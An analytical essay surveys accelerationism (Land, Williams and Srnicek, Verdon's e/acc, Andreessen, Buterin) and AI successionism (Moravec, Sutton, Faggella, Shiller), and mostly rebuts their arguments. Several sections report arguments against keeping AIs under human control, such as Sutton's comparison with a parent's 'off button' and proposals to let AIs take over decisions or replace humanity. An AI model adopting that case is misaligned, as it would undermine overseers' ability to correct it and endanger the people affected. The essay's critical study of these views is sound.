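Land did not call any of this accelerationism. The critic Benjamin Noys gave the word its current meaning in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, where he used it to criticise theorists who wanted to radicalise capitalism on the principle "the worse the better". *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, recounts how some on the left adopted the word within a few years as the name of a programme.

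The programme's main text was Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS*, which the website Critical Legal Thinking published in May 2013. They began with climate breakdown and argued that free-market capitalism could no longer produce the future it promised. They wanted "an alternative modernity" and thought the left would achieve it by taking over capitalism's technology, such as its logistics networks and automated factories, and putting it to common use. In their later book, *Inventing the Future*, they called for full automation, a universal basic income and a shorter working week.

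Left accelerationists accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they said, but only in directions already set by the pursuit of profit. An essay in e-flux also faults him for rejecting politics as sentimental. Left accelerationists want to choose the direction of change as well as its speed, so they fit poorly under the usual definition of accelerationism, which rules out steering.

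Land replied that the project was a contradiction, because anything that keeps speeding society up is capital by definition. This settles the question only for those who accept his definition. The American government paid for the early internet and for the rockets that reached the Moon, and calling that money capital doesn't tell us whether a government could do something similar again. His more damaging remark was that by 2017 left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialist politics. Its demands for a basic income and a shorter working week were indeed old.

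By then Land had moved to the far right. He left Warwick in the late 1990s, had a breakdown, and later settled in Shanghai. In the 2010s he joined the blogger Curtis Yarvin as a leading voice of neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy. Compact traces the change to disappointment with the internet. Land had hoped it would dissolve individuals into anonymous swarms, but Facebook asked everyone for their real name. He came to blame progressives for holding technology back.

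Land also holds what he calls "race realism" and is alarmed by mass immigration, according to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. When Sobchak interviewed him for *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, he said he was alarmed because he likes liberalism and doubts it can survive large demographic change. His alarm is hard to reconcile with *Meltdown*, because if humanity is only a temporary host, the makeup of England's population should hardly matter.

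### Verdon's argument from physics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 among a few people writing under pseudonyms. The name is a play on effective altruism. The best known of them called himself Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs a company that designs chips for AI. In July 2022 he had published the movement's theory as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The argument goes roughly like this:

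- Matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture more energy and turn it into entropy.
- Life, evolution and intelligence are all products of this tendency.
- Companies and states are larger organisms under the same pressure, and capitalism, which moves resources between them, is a form of intelligence.
- Variety and competition help these organisms adapt, while central control holds them back.
- We should therefore speed the process up, towards bigger and smarter civilisations.

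Verdon takes the claim about matter from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation. Free energy is energy that can still do work, and entropy is, loosely, a measure of how far energy has spread out into useless heat. England built on a theorem by Gavin Crooks about how likely a process is to run backwards:

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(entropy produced ÷ k)

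Here k is a very small constant of nature, so a glass that falls and shatters produces so much entropy, measured in units of k, that the pieces will in practice never reassemble. England saw that the same could hold for a clump of molecules. If it absorbs a burst of energy while changing shape, and gives the energy off as heat, it is unlikely to change back. After many such steps, the clump may look designed to absorb energy from that source.

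Verdon turns this into a law that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The theorem doesn't show that, because it compares a process with its own reverse rather than one future with another. When England compared different outcomes in a 2015 article in Nature Nanotechnology, the energy absorbed along the way was one of three factors, together with how much energy each final state stores and how easily the system can get there. A state that would use enormous amounts of energy won't come about if the system has no way to reach it. England offered this as a hypothesis about how lifelike order might begin, not as a forecast about economies.

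The inference from physics to evolution is also loose. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and that is often an organism that uses little energy. Microbes buried under the seabed, for example, have lasted for millions of years on almost none.

The *Notes* start by claiming that the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, but later the goal is to turn it into "utility". The two are very different. A forest fire produces entropy much faster than the living forest did, and a nuclear war would produce it faster still, but nobody in e/acc wants either. Verdon wants civilisation, intelligence and consciousness to spread. Those are respectable goals, but he added them to the physics himself.

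### Fisher's theorem and the market

Verdon's case for competition relies on a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. By this theorem, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how widely its members differ in inherited fitness. Verdon applies it to "any collection of organisms", including firms and states.

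The arithmetic does carry over. Suppose half of an industry consists of firms that grow by 10% a year and the other half of firms that don't grow. The industry grows by 5%. A year later the growing firms make up slightly more than half of it, so its growth rate rises to about 5.2%. Suppose instead that half grow by 30% and half shrink by 20%. The industry again grows by 5% in the first year, but in the second it grows by nearly 11%. The industry's growth rate rises faster when its firms' growth rates differ more. The economist Stan Metcalfe used the theorem in this way in the 1990s, so Verdon's use of it has a precedent.

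But the example works only because every firm keeps its growth rate from one year to the next. Fisher counted only differences that offspring inherit, and a firm that grew through luck passes nothing on. He also left out changes in the environment, such as new rivals or a worse climate, which can lower fitness as fast as selection raises it. Verdon wants variety so that society can adapt to changing conditions. That may be a good idea, but Fisher's theorem describes selection while conditions stay the same.

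"Fitness" also changes meaning, from leaving descendants for an animal to growth for a firm. A company that sells an addictive product can outgrow one that cures a disease, and selection will then lead to more of the addictive product.

For AI, the most serious difficulty is that selection works only if some of the population survives. A restaurant that poisons its customers closes and people eat elsewhere, but if one laboratory in a hundred builds something that kills everyone, the other ninety-nine can't learn from its mistake. Most e/acc supporters regard that risk as negligible. They may be right, but they need a separate argument for it, because the theorem applies only to a population that survives its mistakes.

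Verdon is more convincing on the limits of planning. He argues that regulators have incomplete information, which gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads through everything below. He thinks even total surveillance would not help, because officials can use only models that a human can understand, and an economy is too complicated for those. This is a strong argument against running an economy from the centre, but a weaker one against requiring a company to test a product before selling it. An inspector can check a car's brakes without a model of the whole economy. Markets also work with incomplete information, since a price usually leaves out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling.

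### The "will of the universe"

Verdon argues that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and concludes that we should follow its "will". One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe, and who tells her how the nitrogen in her body will feed younger living things. Even if he is right about the nitrogen, she has good reason to find another doctor, because we can't infer what to want from what tends to happen.

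Verdon could answer that he is only being prudent. If growing civilisations outcompete static ones, people who want theirs to survive should help it grow. That is a much better argument, and it doesn't depend on the universe having a will. But it rests on people's wish to survive, so it supports acceleration only as long as acceleration helps *them* survive, and gives them no reason to support a process that would replace them.

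Verdon says e/acc differs from transhumanism in having no allegiance to biology, though many transhumanists have none either. His more revealing objection is that the focus on transhumanism is "awfully anthropocentric". He expects people to look back on it as we look back on the belief that the sun goes round the Earth, and adds that we would not exist if every species in our ancestry had feared evolutionary forks. Transhumanists ask what would be good for people, whereas Verdon asks how to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe.

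The point about our ancestors is true, but it gives the ancestors themselves little reason to welcome their successors. Neanderthals gained nothing from the success of modern humans. Whether people should welcome the next evolutionary split depends largely on which branch they expect to be on.

Verdon also dismisses the fear that the future might belong to intelligent machines that feel nothing. He thinks conscious systems will outcompete such "zombies" because consciousness comes with higher intelligence, but he gives no evidence for this. If an unconscious machine could do the same work with less energy, the competition he trusts would favour it.

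### Andreessen, Buterin and the range of views

Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles were not thinking about thermodynamics. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes an anonymous supporter whose whole message was to build something hard, whether a family, a start-up or a spaceship, "for everyone who comes next".

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 is in the same spirit. He equates growth with progress and wants abundant energy and AI. He also wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more, spread over several planets, with everyone richer. He lists sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle as enemies, and blames anyone who slows AI down for the deaths it could have prevented.

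It is therefore odd that Andreessen takes a central idea from Land. He writes of a "techno-capital machine", credits Land with the term, and says the machine "works for us". Verso's *A spectre haunts the planet* calls this a revealing error, because Land expects the same process to liquidate the species and celebrates it for that reason. Andreessen may have liked the phrase and disagreed with the philosophy. But he doesn't explain why the machine would keep working for people once it could run without them, a question Land thought he had answered.

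Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied a month later with an essay, *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay usually does harm, but he made an exception for AI, which he thought could become a new dominant species. His alternative, d/acc, takes its "d" from words such as "defensive" and "decentralised". Rather than speed up inventions that make it easier to attack people, he would speed up those that make it easier to protect them, such as vaccines, air filters that stop infections from spreading, secure software, and tools that help the public check what they read. A society that is hard to attack also has less need for a powerful government that watches everyone.

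In January 2025 Buterin went further, saying that if weaker measures looked inadequate, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. That is a much stronger restriction than most supporters of AI regulation have asked for. His distinction between defensive and offensive technology can be hard to apply, because an AI that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. He wants humans to stay in control of events, and he suggested brain-computer interfaces as one way for them to keep up.

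Verdon is at the other end of e/acc. In the *Notes* he calls himself a post-humanist and argues that consciousness will have to move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars. He thinks working on that directly is one of the best things anyone can do. He doesn't call for people to die, and the move could include uploaded humans. But his argument gives humans no claim on the future if another intelligence makes better use of the energy. He attributes post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc", so it was optional even in the founding text.

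| | What should speed up? | Who steers? | What happens to humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capitalism and AI, as one process | Nobody can | They are a temporary host |
| Williams and Srnicek | Technology, beyond the limits of capitalism | The public, through planning | They work less and live better |
| Verdon | Energy use and intelligence | Competition | They have no special claim on the future |
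| Andreessen | Markets, energy and AI | Markets | They multiply and grow rich |
| Buterin | Defensive and decentralising technology | People, by choosing what to build first | They stay in control |

The table shows why accelerationism need not be successionist. It is a view about pace, and Andreessen and Buterin hold versions of it that are meant to serve humans. Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist who welcomed e/acc, also wanted humans to settle the solar system. Not all successionists want speed, either. Dan Faggella hopes for a worthy successor to humanity but would hold back the race to build one.

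The two views are still connected. Someone who opposes all steering of technology can only predict that humans will benefit, as Andreessen does, or decide that it doesn't matter whether they do, as Land does. An accelerationist who insists on human survival, and is not sure that competition will ensure it, will end up wanting some way to slow development, as Buterin did.

### Influence in Washington

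In the 2024 American election, technology investors with e/acc sympathies supplied Donald Trump's campaign with money and many memes. Lê thinks they helped return him to power and that he repaid them. On taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety and announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners were to supply the money, although Lê describes Stargate as a joint venture with the government. According to d'Ancona, Andreessen worked on Trump's transition, and by October 2025 Sobchak was calling him an official White House adviser.

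So people who call for acceleration have had a hearing at the top of the American government. It is less clear how much their philosophy had to do with it. Investors in AI companies have an obvious interest in fewer rules, whether or not they accept e/acc's ideas about entropy. Science and Culture attributes Andreessen's change of party to his belief that the Democrats were trying to dictate terms to Silicon Valley.

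Claims about Land's own influence need even more caution. In October 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's large audience that Land was "huge in Silicon Valley" and linked him to an effort to summon demons through AI. The same month, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from Andreessen's investment firm, discussed Land. D'Ancona concludes that the people building our future are listening to Land. The best evidence of his influence is that Andreessen named him as a patron saint of techno-optimism, but in a list of some fifty names that also includes Adam Smith and Andy Warhol.

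Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the industry and was not in regular contact with anyone there. He had spent years telling his readers to abandon politics, and he called what followed Trump's return a shock he could not claim to have foreseen. He advised Sobchak to cooperate with the process, since nobody can command it. The technology investors around Trump have done nearly the opposite: they backed a winning candidate and asked the government for what they wanted.

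Some readers take Land seriously in order to resist him. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls him accelerationism's sharpest thinker and argues that humanists must answer his best arguments without giving up on human agency. In June 2026 Lê complained that both the terrorists and the technology investors had misunderstood Land. The investors' misunderstanding, at least, is fortunate, because they adopted his enthusiasm for the machine without his reasons for it.

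## Successionism: AI as humanity's heir

Many accelerationists want AI to advance quickly but say little about who should end up in charge. Successionists think AI should inherit the world, or at least that it would be no tragedy if it did. Most of this view's public defenders build machines or follow the industry closely, and they often describe AI as humanity's child.

### Moravec's mind children and de Garis's artilects

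Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave successionism its central image, intelligent machines as humanity's children, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that a computer would need to perform about ten trillion calculations per second to match the human brain, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Both reached it early, although speed alone did not make them think like people. Moravec expected intelligent machines to design their own successors and surpass biological humans.

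Moravec thought living people could join the machines if they wanted to. He described a robot surgeon copying a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer while the patient stays awake. In a later book, *Robot*, he accepted that machines might displace us entirely, but this did not alarm him because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form", a phrase that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes. He thought we should give them every advantage and bow out once we had nothing left to contribute.

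Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected a much bloodier handover. *The Artilect War* (2005) is named after his word for artificial intellects, which he thought could become trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. He predicted that people would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop the Cosmists because they fear artilects would exterminate us. The Terrans would have to strike before the artilects became too strong. De Garis observed that better technology had made major wars deadlier, and extrapolated to a war late this century that would kill billions. A few wars are weak evidence for that forecast, and no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War's death toll, even though weapons have become far more destructive.

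De Garis was torn, but he leaned towards the Cosmists. He saw building godlike minds as almost a religious calling, and he dreaded the war he expected it to cause.

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is the most eminent living defender of succession. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, and shared the Turing Award, a computing prize, for that work. In a recorded talk called "AI Succession", given to a conference in Shanghai in July 2023, he urged people to prepare for the succession from humanity to AI and not to fear it.

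Sutton had presented some of the same ideas in Toronto a few weeks earlier. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. He also warned that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors. Much of this is an argument for equality, which would leave humans in place. It becomes an argument for succession when he adds that humanity is not the final stage of intelligence and should not resist the next one.

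In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton divided the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities. He said that humans can make new minds by having children, but do not understand how those minds work. He predicted that we will understand the minds we design, and that they will be able to design others. Developers do not have that understanding of today's neural networks, which they train rather than design part by part.

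In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI an inevitable step in the universe's development and opposed centralised control based on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes his alternative, "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

David A. Price interviewed Sutton for a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay about people in AI whom Price calls "Cheerful Apocalyptics". In extracts printed in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought their extinction would be OK. He did not claim that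 humans are holding it back, but he was willing to make humanity's survival depend on whether they are.

### Faggella and the New York symposium

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to decide in advance what would make a successor good enough. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It must be conscious, and it must keep extending its own powers and discovering new kinds of value, which he calls autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". He discussed the idea with Brian Thomas Swimme, a cosmologist who denies that humanity is the centre of value, in *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, an episode of his podcast.

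In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She could attend on the condition that she named only the keynote speakers. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. He asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further, and the audience applauded loudly.

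The guests did not all agree. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told them that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him brave for entering the room. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

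Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view", and reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But attendance is weak evidence of belief, as Carson's presence shows. Price calls it a niche position with some influential believers. He also quotes Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer at Microsoft, who says he often hears AI researchers argue for getting out of AI's way. Lanier finds this alarming but thinks the number of believers is small.

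| | What he forecasts | What he welcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Machines outgrow humans and may displace them | Our "mind children" taking over, with humans free to join them by uploading |
| De Garis | A war over artilects that kills billions | The artilects, but not the war |
| Sutton | Power passes to AIs or to humans augmented with AI | The transition, preferably a voluntary one |
| Faggella | Humans will not remain the highest form of intelligence | Only a successor that is conscious and keeps developing |

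### "They are our children"

The argument from parenthood goes like this:

- Good parents want their children to outgrow them and eventually take over from them.
- Advanced AIs will be our children, because we will have made them and taught them what we know.
- So we should want advanced AIs to outgrow us and take over.

Sutton used the comparison with children to argue against keeping AIs under control. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. Hardly any parent would, but parents have a good idea of what children grow into, and a child who goes badly wrong cannot take over the world. Societies also restrain adults who threaten other people's lives, and the parents of a murderer may well agree that he should be locked up.

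The first premise also holds only for some children. Patel pointed out to Sutton that Nazis were human, and that we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of them. He suggested giving AIs the values that good parents try to teach their children, such as honesty and a refusal to take part in harm. Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel did not think so, but said that people can still bring up children well without them.

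Sutton himself weakened the second premise when he told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien. If so, kinship cannot be the reason for handing them the world, because we would first need some other reason to choose to regard them as kin. People who already have children also usually want those children to inherit the future, which replacement by AI would prevent.

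### "Favouring humans is a prejudice"

Successionists borrow another argument from the animal movement. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous as a name for a bias that he compared to racism. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is said to have accused Elon Musk of it for siding with humans against digital minds. Set out in full, the argument is:

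- It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight merely because of its species or the substrate of its mind.
- Anyone who prefers a human future to an AI future gives the interests of AIs less weight for exactly that reason.
- So that preference is wrong.

The first premise is plausible. If an AI could suffer, it would be hard to explain why its suffering mattered less because it happened in silicon. The argument fails at the second premise. Someone can count the interests of AIs fully and still oppose replacement, because equal consideration also requires counting the interests of the billions of people who would lose their lives or their hopes for their children.

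Some successionists rank beings rather than treating them as equals. Faggella has written of a mind that is "above man as man is above rodents". This isn't strictly speciesist, since it ranks beings by their capacities, and Singer too thinks it is worse to kill a being that can plan its future than one that cannot. But campaigners against speciesism wanted to protect less intelligent creatures from more intelligent ones. Humans often treat rodents badly, so Faggella's comparison weakens the case for such an heir.

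In Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google offered the reassurance that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to reconcile with the dodo, the passenger pigeon and Steller's sea cow, which humans wiped out without hating them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the comparison with racism in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined benevolent and far wiser aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that anyone who sided with the aliens because they had the better argument would have misunderstood what ethics is for. He suggested that the right question at that point is whose side you are on. Successionists can reply that racists have asked the same question. But humans who accepted the aliens' conclusion would lose everything, while a racist who gives up his prejudice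 loses nothing he was entitled to.

### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

Derek Shiller, an American philosopher, gave the most careful academic argument for replacement in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", which the journal Bioethics published in 2017. He appealed to duties that many people already think we have to future generations:

- If we can make the future much better at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
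- We will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, and so with better lives than humans have.
- The planet's resources would do more good if they went to those beings than if they went to future humans.
- So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller's argument does not depend on AIs deserving to win or humans being wicked, and its conclusion does not require anyone to die early. The harm would be smallest if people stopped having children and the last generation lived out its life in comfort.

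Even so, the loss may not be small. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that much of what we do depends on our confidence that people will exist after us. He asked readers to imagine that everyone had become infertile. Nobody would die any sooner, but looking for a cure for cancer or restoring a cathedral would seem much less worthwhile. To keep that sense of purpose, the last human generation would need to care about its artificial heirs almost as it would have cared about human ones. Some people might, but many others would grieve.

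Philosophers also disagree about what counts as making the future better. Some think morality requires us to make people happy but gives us no reason to create more happy people. They can agree that we should give future humans good lives and still deny that we should replace them with beings who would have better ones. Shiller's conclusion is much more attractive to those who want to increase the total amount of well-being, regardless of who has it.

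Even on that view, it doesn't follow that humans should disappear. A mind capable of more good may have a claim to a larger share of resources, but it would gain very little by taking our share too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) considers AIs that could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than we can. It compares giving such AIs everything with giving them 99.99% and leaving humans 0.01%. The second division reduces the AIs' well-being by only a ten-thousandth, yet could leave humans with nearly everything they might want. Shiller writes of the planet's resources, but AIs could also use resources beyond it, and a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is over 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

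### "It is going to happen anyway"

Sutton told Patel that succession follows from four claims:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is less decisive than it looks, because countries that disagree about nearly everything have still limited some technologies. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although there is no world government to forbid it. The fourth is only loosely true, because although intelligence gave humans power over other animals, the cleverest people rarely rule countries. AI could be different if it could run an economy without humans.

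Sutton expects power to pass either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", so his conclusion is broader than "AI will replace humanity". A transhumanist who hopes to become one of those humans could agree with every step of his argument. The argument therefore does not show that humans must lose their place, and it needs a further premise to justify any course of action. Sutton supplies one when he says people should think positively about succession and prepare for it.

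It isn't clear how anyone could prepare without trying to influence the result. Sutton agrees that some outcomes would be bad and that we should try to make the future good. But he finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve in a particular way, and recommends that people concentrate on their own lives and families. Earlier in the interview he had said he was open to change because he thought the present situation was pretty bad. Patel replied that someone in Russia before the revolution who thought the tsar was doing a bad job would still want to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

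### Any winner, or only a worthy one?

Successionists disagree about whether an AI must prove worthy before it succeeds humanity. Some, like Verdon, trust competition to settle the matter. He expects conscious minds to win, so he sees little need to choose a successor in advance. Faggella thinks the winner could be worthless, because a race rewards whichever laboratory finishes first, and that laboratory's AI might have enormous power but no inner life. By his standards, that would be a disaster even to someone who didn't care about humans, because consciousness would die out.

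Faggella therefore has a reason to oppose an AI race that doesn't depend on saving humanity. He has called for the great powers, above all the United States and China, to agree on which posthuman futures to aim for and to govern AI development accordingly. In 2025 he told WIRED that his movement was not campaigning for the destruction of mankind and, if anything, wanted AI progress to slow down so that it could go in the right direction.

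In 2003 Bostrom calculated how much would be lost through delay for someone who wants as many good lives as possible across the universe. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1% of the total. Reducing the chance of losing everything by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom had human descendants mainly in mind, but the calculation is the same for a successionist who hopes that AIs will enjoy those lives. A successionist who thinks a hurried laboratory has even a small chance of building the wrong heir should want it to slow down.

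In the short run, then, Faggella can support the same policies as people who want humans to stay in charge permanently. They would disagree once someone built an AI that met his conditions, because he would want it to take over, while Carson would still want AI to be a tool.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI researcher Jan Kulveit accuses many successionists of switching between two claims. The first is that some form of succession might happen one day and even be desirable, which is hard to rule out. The second is that the kinds of succession we are likely to get if nobody intervenes would be good, which is much harder to believe. Faggella's conditions protect him from this charge, but they are difficult to apply because nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, and he has not settled who would decide whether an AI meets them.

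### Value to whom?

Samuel objects to judging humanity from a cosmic vantage point. She argues that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us". The universe has no preferences that we would violate by declining to make way for something grander.

This is a good reply to Sutton's suggestion that we take "the point of view of the universe", but it is less effective against Shiller. If artificial beings enjoyed their lives, those lives would be valuable to them, and Shiller could compare the two populations without appealing to the universe's point of view. Samuel's point still matters because it leaves humans free to give special weight to their own survival, much as parents may save their own child from a fire before two strangers.

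Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, raises a different complaint, that successionists treat humans as expendable while giving them a grand role as the stepping stone to AI. These views don't contradict each other, since humans could be essential to creating AI and still be unnecessary once it exists. The problem is that people care whether they are discarded.

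### Consent

Hardly anyone has agreed to be replaced. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could succeed only by force or trickery. He adds that people now alive have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come after them.

Sutton partly answers that ordinary people have never had much control. Most of humanity has no say over nuclear weapons, and even citizens of democracies can feel that their governments are out of control. That is true, but it is a reason to give people more say rather than take away the little they have. Sutton also told Patel that he wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". It is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable, since people can't meaningfully volunteer for something that will happen whether or not they agree.

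Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a more careful reply to a related worry about handing decisions to AIs that reflect well on philosophical questions. Such a handover need not involve human extinction. The writer expects these AIs to make fewer terrible moral mistakes than humans would. To the objection that this would disenfranchise people, the writer replies that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously, once we count those expected to exist later. This argument depends on treating beings who may never exist as though they had been denied a vote. Living people can be asked, and a good adviser could try to persuade them before taking over.

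### The heir might feel nothing

An AI could write moving poetry and run a civilisation without experiencing anything. Bostrom has compared a world of such machines to a Disneyland without children, because nobody would be there to enjoy its marvels.

Moravec thought that a mind consists of its pattern and processes, so a machine with the right organisation would have experiences as we do. According to Price, the Cheerful Apocalyptics also regard silicon and biology as just different substrates. They may be right that a machine could have experiences, but that wouldn't show that any particular AI has the right organisation. Language models learn to talk about feelings from text written by people who had them, so their statements about feelings are little evidence of whether they have any.

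One of the two possible mistakes is also far worse than the other. Humans who wrongly refuse to hand over to a conscious AI can change their minds in a century, but if they hand over to an unconscious one and die out, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. Successionists can point out that refusing also does harm if the AIs we keep in service are suffering. That would be a strong reason to treat them well or stop making them, but not a reason to let them replace us.

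### Why the idea might spread anyway

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his essay is mostly about why people might adopt it whether or not it is true. He treats ideas as memes, which spread from mind to mind, change along the way and compete for attention. A meme can succeed by relieving cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.

Kulveit sees plenty of that discomfort around AI. People who build it usually know the argument that it could end in catastrophe, but they want to see themselves as heroes. Human extinction is dreadful to think about, and so is the milder prospect of becoming obsolete. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and several centuries of experience have taught them that technological progress is usually good. A researcher who comes to believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir can stop worrying on every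 count, because they can then see their work as heroic, the outcome as destined and the future as bright.

Such a belief can emerge without anyone designing it, as people recombine popular ideas and the most comforting combinations spread. Kulveit thinks it draws on contempt for human cruelty, campaigns to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, stories of inevitable progress and the worship of strength. Chatbots may also contribute, since those that claim to be conscious can win users' sympathy and protection. But companies train their products to seem harmless and often to deny having feelings, so he expects AIs to spread a softened version that emphasises partnership between humans and machines.

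His account implies that successionism should be most common among people close to the development of advanced AI, and become more common as such AI gets nearer. The guest list in New York and Lanier's dinner conversations fit this. But people who work on AI also think about it more than others do, so they would be overrepresented among successionists even if only good arguments persuaded them. Kulveit offers no way to tell the two explanations apart.

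One could easily tell a similar story about Kulveit's own side. People who expect AI to kill everyone can take comfort in feeling that they know a momentous secret and are fighting to save the world. A comforting belief can still be true, so the arguments for succession need to be answered on their merits. Kulveit claims only that knowing about the pressure gives some protection from it. He advises people to pause when an elegant solution to their worries about AI also makes them the hero.

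## What has to carry over from humanity

Most people who argue about posthumans, successionists included, would be sorry if nothing of humanity lasted. They disagree about what has to last. There are five main candidates:

- living persons, so that people alive today go on living;
- the biological species, so that there are still members of *Homo sapiens*;
- a line of descent, so that whoever comes later comes from us;
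- human values, so that love, fairness, curiosity and the rest still guide what happens;
- consciousness or intelligence of any kind, so that the universe still contains minds.

Some of these can survive without others. In the ordinary course of history, everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, but the other four will continue. If everybody uploaded and nobody had children, those people might survive even though the species ended. Our great-grandchildren could reject everything we value, and aliens who had never heard of us could share our values. The last candidate combines intelligence and consciousness, though a machine might be intelligent without being conscious.

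Transhumanists care most about living persons and human values. Bostrom is willing to give up human biology. Vox distinguishes transhumanists, who want some version of humanity to continue, from successionists, who want descendants that leave it behind. Genetic engineering preserves a line of descent and, unless the edits become extreme, the species, but it does not keep the parents alive. Supporters of merging with AI want their own minds to survive.

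Accelerationism itself requires none of the five candidates to carry over. Andreessen and Buterin want people to flourish, but Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes an e/acc website professing "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Successionists require only the last candidate, though Faggella insists on consciousness and Land cares about intelligence.

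### Five possible heirs

The differences are easier to see if we imagine a future in which all that remains of humanity is one kind of being.

| Who remains | What has carried over | How the views judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Children chosen by embryo selection | Everything except the people now alive | All can accept them as heirs, though some want far more change |
| People now alive, with memory implants | All five | All can accept them, with the same reservation |
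| Uploaded people | Human values; the persons too, unless an upload is only a copy; consciousness, if software can have it | Transhumanists and supporters of merging disagree among themselves |
| AIs trained on human writing that share many human values | Those values, and descent in a cultural sense; nobody knows about consciousness | Many successionists would accept them, but most transhumanists would not |
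| AIs with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips | Intelligence | Nearly everyone rejects them |

Habermas and Sandel object to parents designing a child, but neither doubts that the child is fully human. Land and Faggella would be disappointed by a future of genetically selected children because too little would have changed.

A memory implant also passes most of Bostrom's tests for whether someone remains the same person, since it adds a capacity without taking anything away. But if the manufacturer could rewrite what the implant stored, the owner would keep her memories only as long as the company let her.

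People who otherwise want the same things can disagree about uploading. If an upload is only a copy, a woman who uploaded to stay alive has failed, however faithfully the copy carries on her projects. A successionist could be satisfied with the copy as long as it was conscious.

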